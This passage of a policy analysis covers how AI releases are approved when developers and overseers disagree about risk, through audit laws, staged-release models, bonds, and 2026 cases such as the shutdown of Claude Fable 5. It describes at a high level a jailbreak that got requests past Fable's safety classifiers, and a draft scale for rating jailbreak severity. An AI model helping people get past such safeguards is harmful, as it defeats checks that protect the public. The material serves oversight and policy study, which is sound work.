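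METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it avoids one of the pressures that the auditors in Gujarat faced. But it relies on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI for free access to their models. A developer that disliked a review could refuse access next time, much as a polluting plant could hire a more lenient auditor. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that this dependence hasn't silenced it, although outsiders can't see which criticisms a reviewer left out.

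Reviews are also still optional in many cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not.

### A common scale for bypasses

When officials and Anthropic argued about the Fable bypass, they had no agreed way to say how serious it was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards. The levels run from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic says it wants developers and governments to discuss these risks in consistent terms.

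An assessor scores four things and adds up the scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

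The draft illustrates this last rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

A common scale could change a decision. Suppose each level is four times as serious as the one below, and the overseer's loss of 1,900 corresponds to CJS-3. If the evidence showed that the right level was CJS-2, the loss would fall to 475, which would lower the overseer's threshold for approval from 0.95 to 0.83. Its belief of 0.90 would then be high enough for it to approve the release.

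But the choice of baseline favours one side's argument. Anthropic had said in June that other public models could find the same flaws as the bypassed Fable. If that is correct, the bypass would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. An overseer could object that when several developers release similar models, each can point to the others, and none appears to add any risk. The two sides would also still have to decide which level justifies withdrawing a model, and they have different stakes in that decision.

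### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

An outside reviewer usually sees what the developer has prepared, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see tests and incidents as they happen. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to notice an unreported failure, but also more likely to start thinking like the company. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed.

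Later that month, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed a White House accord that calls on them to use independent external audits. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge. A company that is eager to release a system can therefore drop its auditors.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 goes further than those of California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may make them read these on its premises and restrict their notes.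 The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow the developer's own published safety framework. This is a narrower question than whether a system is safe. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still release a system that an overseer would put at 0.90.

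The Act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't require the developer to rotate auditors or anyone else to repeat the checks. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors had the same reason under the old system, although its rules on rotation were stricter on paper.

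According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so it does not prohibit honest optimism.

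California chose a voluntary system. Its SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, says the law takes effect on 1 January and sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, with requirements for their expertise and methods. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence. An overseer couldn't infer much from a developer's refusal to volunteer, because the developer might only want to avoid the expense or the risk of a leak.

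Federal law may override some of these rules. Tam notes that some of the bills pending in Congress would require independent audits. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers. But in November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one.

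## Which approval rules work when beliefs differ?

When a developer is more optimistic than its overseer, limiting how many people may use a system until more evidence arrives works better than charging the developer for the harm the system does. An optimistic developer expects to pay little, so the charge does little to restrain it, while a limit on users works whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove a version of this claim, but their result depends on whose beliefs count, whether anyone can undo a release, and whether both sides accept the evidence.

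### A model of limited release

In the model introduced earlier, each copy of an algorithm does a little harm to everyone. The model has two periods, the short run and the long run. Nobody knows how large the harm is, but the developer's estimate is no higher than that of a planner who acts for society. Both learn from evidence, but neither changes its mind on hearing the other's opinion.

In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or to a limited number of users, *μ*. The chance that a limited release reveals anything about the harm is

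(*μ*/*κ*)^*α*,

where *κ* is the number of users that guarantees a result and *α* lies between 0 and 1. If *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is 1/2, 100 users give a 10% chance of learning something and 2,500 give a 50% chance. In the second period, both sides see the result, and the developer then sells to everyone or withdraws the algorithm.

If the planner expects little enough harm, it wants full release at once. Otherwise it wants a test first, and the best size depends on how much a result is worth. Let *R* be the expected value of an informative result, divided by the net harm expected from testing on all *κ* users. The best number of users is

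*κ*(*αR*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*.

With the figures above and an *R* of 0.6, the planner tests on 900 people and has a 30% chance of learning something. The planner always tests on at least a few people, because the first users each add the most to that chance and the model leaves out the fixed costs of testing. An optimistic developer expects less harm during the test and better results. If it puts *R* at 1.2, it wants to test on 3,600 people.

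### Why charges for harm fail

A regulator cannot rely on charging an optimistic developer for whatever harm its algorithm later causes, because the developer expects a small bill. Charging for expected harm at release, based on the regulator's own beliefs, can instead produce the right decision about full release. In the running example, the overseer puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.90 and so expects harm of 0.10 × 1,900 = 190. A developer that expects to gain 90 from release would not pay 190, so it would not release. If the overseer's belief rose to 0.98, the charge would fall to 38 and the developer would release.

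An optimistic developer wants to test on too many users, even after paying for the expected harm to society, because it expects better results than the planner does. To correct this, the regulator would have to add a charge based on the difference between the developer's and the planner's expectations. But the regulator can't observe what the developer expects, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

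A single charge for all developers doesn't solve this. Suppose under some charge one developer has an *R* of 1.2 and another has an *R* of 1.8, so they want 3,600 and 8,100 users, while the planner wants each to have 900. A higher charge that halves both ratios brings the first developer to 900 but leaves the second at 2,025. A charge that cuts both ratios to a third brings the second to 900 but the first to only 400, whereas a cap of 900 gives the right number for both.

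Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a tax that achieves the same results as the cap. It takes at least all the revenue of any developer whose number of users differs from the approved number, so it is effectively a cap enforced through the tax system.

### The two-stage rule

In the first stage of the preferred rule, the regulator allows full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm to everyone, and otherwise caps the number of users. In the second stage, it reviews the evidence and either approves the algorithm for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the planner does and will sell up to the cap. A developer more pessimistic than society might stop short of the cap, and society would then learn less than it wanted.

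Suppose the first stage in the running example lasts a tenth of the system's commercial life, and a limited release reaches 5% of users. Limited and full releases both produce the same evidence as the earlier test, which passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Benefit and harm build up evenly over time.

| Plan | Developer expects | Overseer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Full release, withdrawn if the system fails | 92 | 50 |
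| Release to 5%, then to everyone if the system passes | 84 | 59 |
| Full release that nobody can withdraw | 90 | −100 |

Both sides prefer the limited release to a ban. The developer still prefers to start with full release, but only by about 9 units, and the overseer prefers the limited release by about 10.

Financial regulators already use a similar approach. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have copied it. They also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer limiting a release voluntarily.

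The two-stage rule settles the decision, but the two sides may still disagree. The regulator uses its own beliefs to interpret the result, so the developer may still think a withdrawal order is wrong. Both sides must also accept the test. If the regulator thinks nearly all unsafe systems would pass the limited release, a pass won't persuade it to approve the second stage. It then has no reason to allow the first stage, since it expects a small loss and no useful evidence.

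The rule also treats the algorithm as fixed. In a September 2024 version of the model, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose how novel to make the algorithm, and more novelty brings more uncertainty about harm. Testing and approval still limit the damage, but they no longer guarantee the best outcome, because the developer may choose the wrong level of novelty before the regulator gets involved.

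### Whose beliefs count as society's?

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the planner's beliefs, so their rule is best only for someone who accepts those beliefs. The next table shows the sum of the developer's and the overseer's payoffs under each side's belief.

| Plan | Total if 0.98 is right | Total if 0.90 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, withdrawn if the system fails | 178 | 128 |
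| Release to 5% first | 164 | 133 |
| Full release that nobody can withdraw | 150 | −50 |

If full release is reversible, starting with 5% of users leaves the two sides 14 worse off if the developer is right and 5 better off if the overseer is right, so the choice depends on whose belief one trusts. If full release is irreversible, starting with 5% is better under either belief. A developer and an overseer who cannot agree on a probability may therefore agree that a system should go through a reversible stage first.

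The model also assigns society a single belief, but it is unclear where a real overseer would get one. Experts don't agree on one. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who like Hinton have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, dismiss such fears as overblown. If the overseer is too pessimistic, perhaps because officials fear blame, the rule enforces that mistake.

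### Learning while waiting, or learning from use

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to adopt AI slowly or quickly. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise the debate, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) favour delay because, in their model, people learn about the risk of disaster over time, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about the risk by using the technology, which can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible.

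In the running example, this assumption determines whether the overseer does better by waiting or by allowing a limited release. If the evidence would arrive after the first stage even without a release, waiting is worth 0.9 × 66.5 = 59.9 to the overseer, slightly more than the 59.4 it expects from the limited release. If only use can produce the evidence, waiting is worth nothing. Whether waiting is better may therefore depend on the harm at issue. Laboratory tests can show whether a model can break into a computer network, but not how millions of people will come to rely on it.

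Whether a release can be reversed depends largely on its form. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have copied. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a single decision, in which the regulator approves the algorithm only if it already expects the benefits to exceed the harm. But a developer can preserve the chance to learn by offering a model through its own servers before publishing the weights.

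A drawback of waiting to publish weights is that it delays only those who can't get a similar model elsewhere. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After a year of restriction, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. Publishing the weights then would give the capability to the other half of the defenders and 39% of the attackers for the first time.

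This doesn't show that publishing is right. Casual criminals rarely have substitutes, so they might gain the most, and some losses would be permanent. Commey assumes the rates rather than measuring them, and finds that each of the four release policies in the model is best under some assumptions. A developer and an overseer could easily disagree about these rates too.

### Staged release as a head start

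A staged release can also reduce harm even if nobody learns anything from it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a race between attackers, who need only a working method of attack, and defenders, who must find a flaw, write a repair, test it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get a better model on the same day, defenders are still at a disadvantage because they have more to do. If defenders get it first, they can repair flaws before attackers can use it to look for them. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

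In one set of calculations, an early-access period is best for both the defenders and the developer. The evidence is limited because the figures for what successive models can do came from a panel of language models.

A head start helps only if defenders finish their work before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders need three months on average, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. If each has a constant chance of succeeding on any given day, a typical defender has a 27% chance of finishing in time with a 30-day head start and a 57% chance with a 90-day head start. An overseer that doubts every available test might still accept this kind of staged release, because it lowers expected harm even if the overseer's belief about the model never changes.

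### When the developer pays for the evidence

In drug approval, the company usually pays for trials and decides whether to continue them. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani model this arrangement in "Research and the Approval Process" (2019). In their model, the applicant and evaluator have the same beliefs and see the same results, so they disagree only because they have different stakes.

An overseer can do better by promising in advance when it will approve a system, as the running example shows. Suppose each test costs the developer 50. After one pass, the overseer's belief is 0.988, above its approval threshold of 0.95. But a second test would cost the overseer nothing and raise its expected payoff from 77 to 92, so it is tempted to require one. The developer would expect to gain 42 if it had to pay for only one test. If it foresees the second, it expects to lose 8 and never starts, leaving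 the overseer with nothing. If the overseer instead promises in advance to approve after one pass, the developer is willing to start and the overseer's expected payoff is 66.5.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that if research is expensive enough, letting the applicant decide when to stop it is best for the two sides combined. An overseer that keeps asking for more evidence may get less evidence overall.

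In Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting's "Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas" (2007), a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and chooses how much to test it in public and whether to apply for approval. The regulator can therefore learn from the decision to apply. Suppose the test costs 80. A developer that privately puts the probability of safety at 0.98 expects 92 from a release that depends on the result, so it pays for the test. A developer at 0.85 expects only 75, so it gives up. An application is then evidence that the system is safe, but 85% of the systems that developers abandon this way are also safe. If the test cost 20, both developers would apply, and the regulator would learn nothing from the application itself.

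### Thresholds fixed in advance

A developer and an overseer can often agree on a rule for interpreting a test before they see its result, even if they would disagree afterwards. Suppose a test passes 80% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and the proposed rule is to release the system only if it passes. The developer expects a payoff of 78 from this rule and the overseer expects 53, so both prefer it to a ban.

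However, as shown earlier, a failure on this test leaves the developer's belief at 0.92, so it would still expect to gain about 58 by releasing the system. The agreement therefore needs something to enforce it, such as a law or a deposit of more than 58 that the developer loses if it releases a system that failed.

The overseer also has to keep its side of the agreement. If it can raise the threshold after a pass, the developer faces the same problem as an applicant that must pay for test after test. But people who fix a threshold before they understand a system may choose the wrong measure. They can allow for this by agreeing in advance on who may change the threshold and what evidence would justify a change.

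### Bonds and liability as bets

A bond is money that a developer deposits before a release and loses if the system causes serious harm. American coal companies must post similar bonds before mining to guarantee that they will restore the land. A bond on an AI system is a bet between parties with different beliefs, like the one in the earlier discussion of the no-trade theorem.

Suppose the developer in the running example posts a bond of 1,000, which goes to the overseer if the system proves unsafe. The developer puts the chance of this at 2%, so it expects to lose 20 on the bond and still expects to gain 70 overall. The overseer puts the chance at 10%, so it expects to receive 100, which offsets the 100 it expects to lose from the release. Any bond between 1,000 and 4,500 leaves both sides at least as well off as a ban, by their own beliefs.

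An optimistic developer should accept a bond like this because it expects the bond to cost very little. If it refuses, it may be less confident than it says. A developer that privately put the probability of safety at 0.90 would expect to lose 50 from a release with a 1,000 bond, so it would refuse. With a 1,500 bond, a developer would accept only if it put the probability at 0.95 or higher, which is the overseer's own threshold. As with a developer's willingness to go to court, the overseer can learn something about the system from this choice only if the developer's confidence comes from a private test.

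But a bond only shifts the expected loss to the developer, without making the system safer. At the overseer's belief of 0.90, the two sides' combined expected loss from a release is 50, with or without a bond. The planner of Guerreiro and colleagues adds up everyone's payoffs, so it ignores such transfers and still refuses the release. An overseer that accepts the bond risks the safety of people who may never receive any of the money.

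Liability is a similar bet without a deposit, and it is weaker because a company can't lose more than it has. A developer with only 500 to lose has a release threshold of 500/600, or 0.83, even if a court could order it to pay 1,900. Guerreiro and colleagues model this limit by capping payments at the developer's revenue. Under that cap, charges for actual harm fail even if both sides hold the same beliefs. Upfront charges still lead to the right decision about full release, but they let the developer test on too many people. The two-stage rule still works because it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.

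Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's belief with the insurer's. An insurer that shared the overseer's belief would charge at least 100 for 1,000 of cover, more than the 90 the developer expects from release, so the developer would not release the system. An insurer that put the probability of safety at 0.98 could charge as little as 20, and the release would go ahead.

Requiring insurance works only if someone will sell it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers are trying to exclude AI from corporate policies, and where nobody offers cover, the requirement amounts to a ban. Some harms are also too large for any insurer to pay for, or too hard to trace to a particular model. If victims could prove the cause only half the time, the bond in the example would have to double to 2,000 to give the overseer the same expected payment.

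### How a weak rule can lower safety

A minimum safety standard can make a system less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to make the system safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product.

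Suppose the final product earns twice its safety level, the two companies split the revenue equally, and improving safety by *x* costs either of them *x*². With no rule, the developer raises safety to 0.5 and the specialist raises it to 1.0.

| Minimum standard | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
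| 0.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The standard of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than that. It guarantees that the specialist will reach 0.9 even if the developer does nothing, so the developer stops investing in safety. The specialist then has to do all the safety work and has no reason to go beyond the minimum. Setting standards for both companies prevents this, and here it also leaves both better off because each can count on the other's investment.

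Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect in a wide range of cases where the developer would have invested in safety without a rule and the specialist makes a profit. The companies in their model don't disagree about risk, and customers reward safety, which they may not do when the harm falls on other people. The result still matters to an overseer that wants to regulate only particular uses of AI, because a low standard for those uses may lead the developer to drop precautions it was already taking.

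### What overseers can order now

No major legal power over general-purpose models yet matches the two-stage rule. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is closest to the rule's second stage. Developers must evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks and notify the European Commission, but they do not need its approval before release. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act allowed the Commission to use these powers from 2 August 2026, and to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

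Before requiring any measures under the Act, the Commission can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. The two sides can then agree on a limited release without a contest. However, a power to withdraw a model has little effect once its weights are public. Developers can also try out AI systems under supervision in sandboxes, which Guerreiro and colleagues see as evidence of Europe's preference for testing, but the Act doesn't make every developer of a general-purpose model use one.

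The voluntary US order of 2 June 2026 concerns the first stage but gives officials no power to refuse a release. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing planned for May over fears for American competitiveness and cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

The order also relies on a secret threshold. Officials are to set it through classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* says the director of the National Security Agency controls which models count as "covered". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold. But developers can't determine on their own whether a model is covered, and the public can't tell whether officials moved the threshold after seeing the results.

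Developers also set thresholds in advance in their frameworks. Landolt and colleagues describe those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which each specify capabilities that require extra safeguards or rule out deployment. They criticise the frameworks for covering whether to deploy a model but not when different groups should get access.

A framework also binds a developer only as long as the developer chooses to keep it. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. An overseer relying on the old promise could not have enforced it.

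## How have actual disputes over AI releases unfolded?

Of four prominent disputes in 2026, one ended after an 18-day shutdown, one ended before launch when the developer accepted a limited release, and two were still open in late November. Much of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from unnamed people on one side.

### Claude Fable 5: the order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software, and Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before launch. It also says that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Nobody had found a universal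 jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks. A person close to the company said officials knew about the launch in advance and did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite people familiar with Amazon who said Jassy had first mentioned the problem to officials on a call about something else. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, says it was unclear whether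 the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. The government's account comes from David Sacks, a White House adviser, and unnamed officials. One official told Politico that export controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic's account comes from its public statements and unnamed people close to the company.

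| | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company | No sign of a national-security concern before a demand with a 90-minute deadline |
| Demand | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model; Amodei refused | Take both models down, with no details of the threat |
| The finding | Proof of a danger to national security | A narrow bypass that gave users nothing they could not get from other models |
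| Use by a China-linked group | Suspected, according to Semafor's unnamed sources | The White House never raised it with the company |

The written order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's source told Axios that the 90 minutes began with a phone call at 1 p.m., while The Decoder reports that they began with the written order. Either way, the company had little time to find out what officials knew.

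### Why the two sides read one report differently

Private information explains only part of the Fable dispute. Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, according to Herrera and Nolan. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had also reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the government's decision. Officials may have had other evidence, such as the suspected use by a China-linked group, but Nolan reports it was unclear what supported that suspicion.

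The two sides also used different baselines. Anthropic compared what the bypassed Fable had done with what other models could do. It later reported that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same. Officials compared Fable with what Mythos could do if the safeguards failed. One told Axios that other models were not a threat to national security because none had reached Mythos's level. On that view, a minor bypass matters because a more serious one may follow.

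In the running example, a difference like this can cause a dispute even when both sides have the same evidence. Suppose officials put the probability that Fable was safe at 0.96 before the launch, just above their threshold of 0.95. If they thought the Amazon finding was three times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one, their odds would fall from 24:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89, and they would want the model withdrawn. If Anthropic thought the finding was equally likely from either kind of system, its probability would stay at 0.98. Even if it agreed with the officials about the finding, its probability would fall only to 0.94, still well above its threshold of 0.80, so it might not have withdrawn the model.

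More than one product was also at stake. Anthropic, worth $965 billion at its latest funding round, had filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. If it feared a precedent for every later model, even a small difference in expectations could have ruled out a compromise. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos largely because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system.

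Officials also had reasons unrelated to the bypass to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecoms company and that Anthropic did so quickly. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to the *Post*.

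A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. This is one side's claim about what would have happened, but it suggests that officials saw the company's confidence as a bad sign rather than a reassurance.

### What outside experts thought of the order

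Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents and that the model had given the kind of help defenders need. An unnamed source cited by Fortune (2026) claimed that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have increased tensions with the White House and helped bring on the order. A second opinion is less persuasive when one side picks the expert, as with the factory auditors in Gujarat.

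In an open letter, security experts objected that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write export-control law for models that people use over the internet.

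These critics had a strong point about the remedy. Press accounts said that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many specialists say that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows how to prevent this completely, so demanding perfect safeguards would amount to a ban. However, the critics could not judge any evidence that officials had kept secret, and even if an expert finds one bypass harmless, the next one may not be.

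Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. If reporting a flaw can lead to a shutdown within a day, developers have a reason to report fewer flaws or to avoid tests that might find them.

### What ended the shutdown

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as running and defending critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

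In the running example, a limited release to users like these was acceptable to an overseer that still opposed full release.

Anthropic also worked with the government on the new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks.

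Fable's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, because Anthropic had set a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got only requests within that margin past the classifiers. If so, the technique had let no dangerous requests through, and the fix reassured the government by blocking more harmless requests from users of the coding tools.

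Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it supports Anthropic's view that the original bypass was minor. It also suggests that the new classifier was not the only reason the government changed its mind, since its own testers thought the old safeguards were strong too.

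Anthropic's promises may have mattered as much. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds that Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list has four commitments:

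- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this continued nearly two years of work by Anthropic and the government. But early access to both the model and its safeguards gives officials a chance to object before customers depend on a system. Anthropic also began drafting the jailbreak severity scale with Amazon and other companies.

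### What the shutdown cost

The shutdown left Anthropic's customers without either model for 18 days. Organisations using Mythos to repair software also lost access to it for two weeks or more, so the order removed some of the benefits the government wanted.

The United States also lost some trust abroad. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. French politicians of different parties argued that a country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it overnight. If customers abroad turn to other suppliers, both American developers and the American government are worse off.

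The two sides could not have signed the final agreement on 12 June, because the new classifier did not yet exist. They might have agreed that Anthropic would pause Fable while it built the classifier, and officials say they offered something close to this. Anthropic's source says that officials also demanded the removal of Mythos and gave no details of the threat. If the government's account is right, Anthropic turned down better terms than the ones it got, but if Anthropic's is right, it never had a realistic chance to compare them.

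### GPT-5.6: a limited launch at the government's request

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 24 June Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

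Two days later, Altman announced a preview for partners that the administration had approved. OpenAI launched the model more widely in July.

OpenAI could accept the preview without sharing the government's view of the risk. In the earlier example, a developer that put its chance of winning a contest at 0.8 refused a limited release worth 47. If its estimate falls below about 0.69, the limited release becomes the better choice, even if its belief about safety stays the same. The Fable order gave OpenAI good reason to lower its own estimate, because officials had acted within a day of hearing about a problem and Anthropic had complied the same evening.

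Ghaffary and Eastland write that OpenAI limited the release "under pressure". A person familiar with the Fable order predicted this effect, telling Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". OpenAI negotiated the preview, but did so knowing what had just happened to Anthropic. No compulsory licensing law backed the request, since the executive order of 2 June made early access voluntary.

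Restricting a launch is also less disruptive than recalling a model. Customers had not yet built products on GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a service they relied on. The wait may have been easier for OpenAI because it faced less risk of losing customers while Fable was unavailable.

The subject of the disagreement is less clear. Altman objected to officials choosing the customers, and the whole dispute may have been about who decides. The government seems to have been worried about cyberattacks. Stan describes the preview as a way to limit who could misuse the model at first, which would help even if nobody learned anything from the preview. The details of the request come mostly from Altman's message to his staff, so they give OpenAI's side.

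### The Pentagon: a government that wanted fewer limits

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude more freely than the company would allow. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but talks over a wider deployment broke down that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that work without human control, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.

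On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and formal notice followed on 4 March. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Herrera and Nolan say the government had never before applied it to an American business.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. PC Gamer quotes its February statement that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly. On weapons, Anthropic argued that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough". It accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, and says the Pentagon did not take up its offer to help make the systems more reliable.

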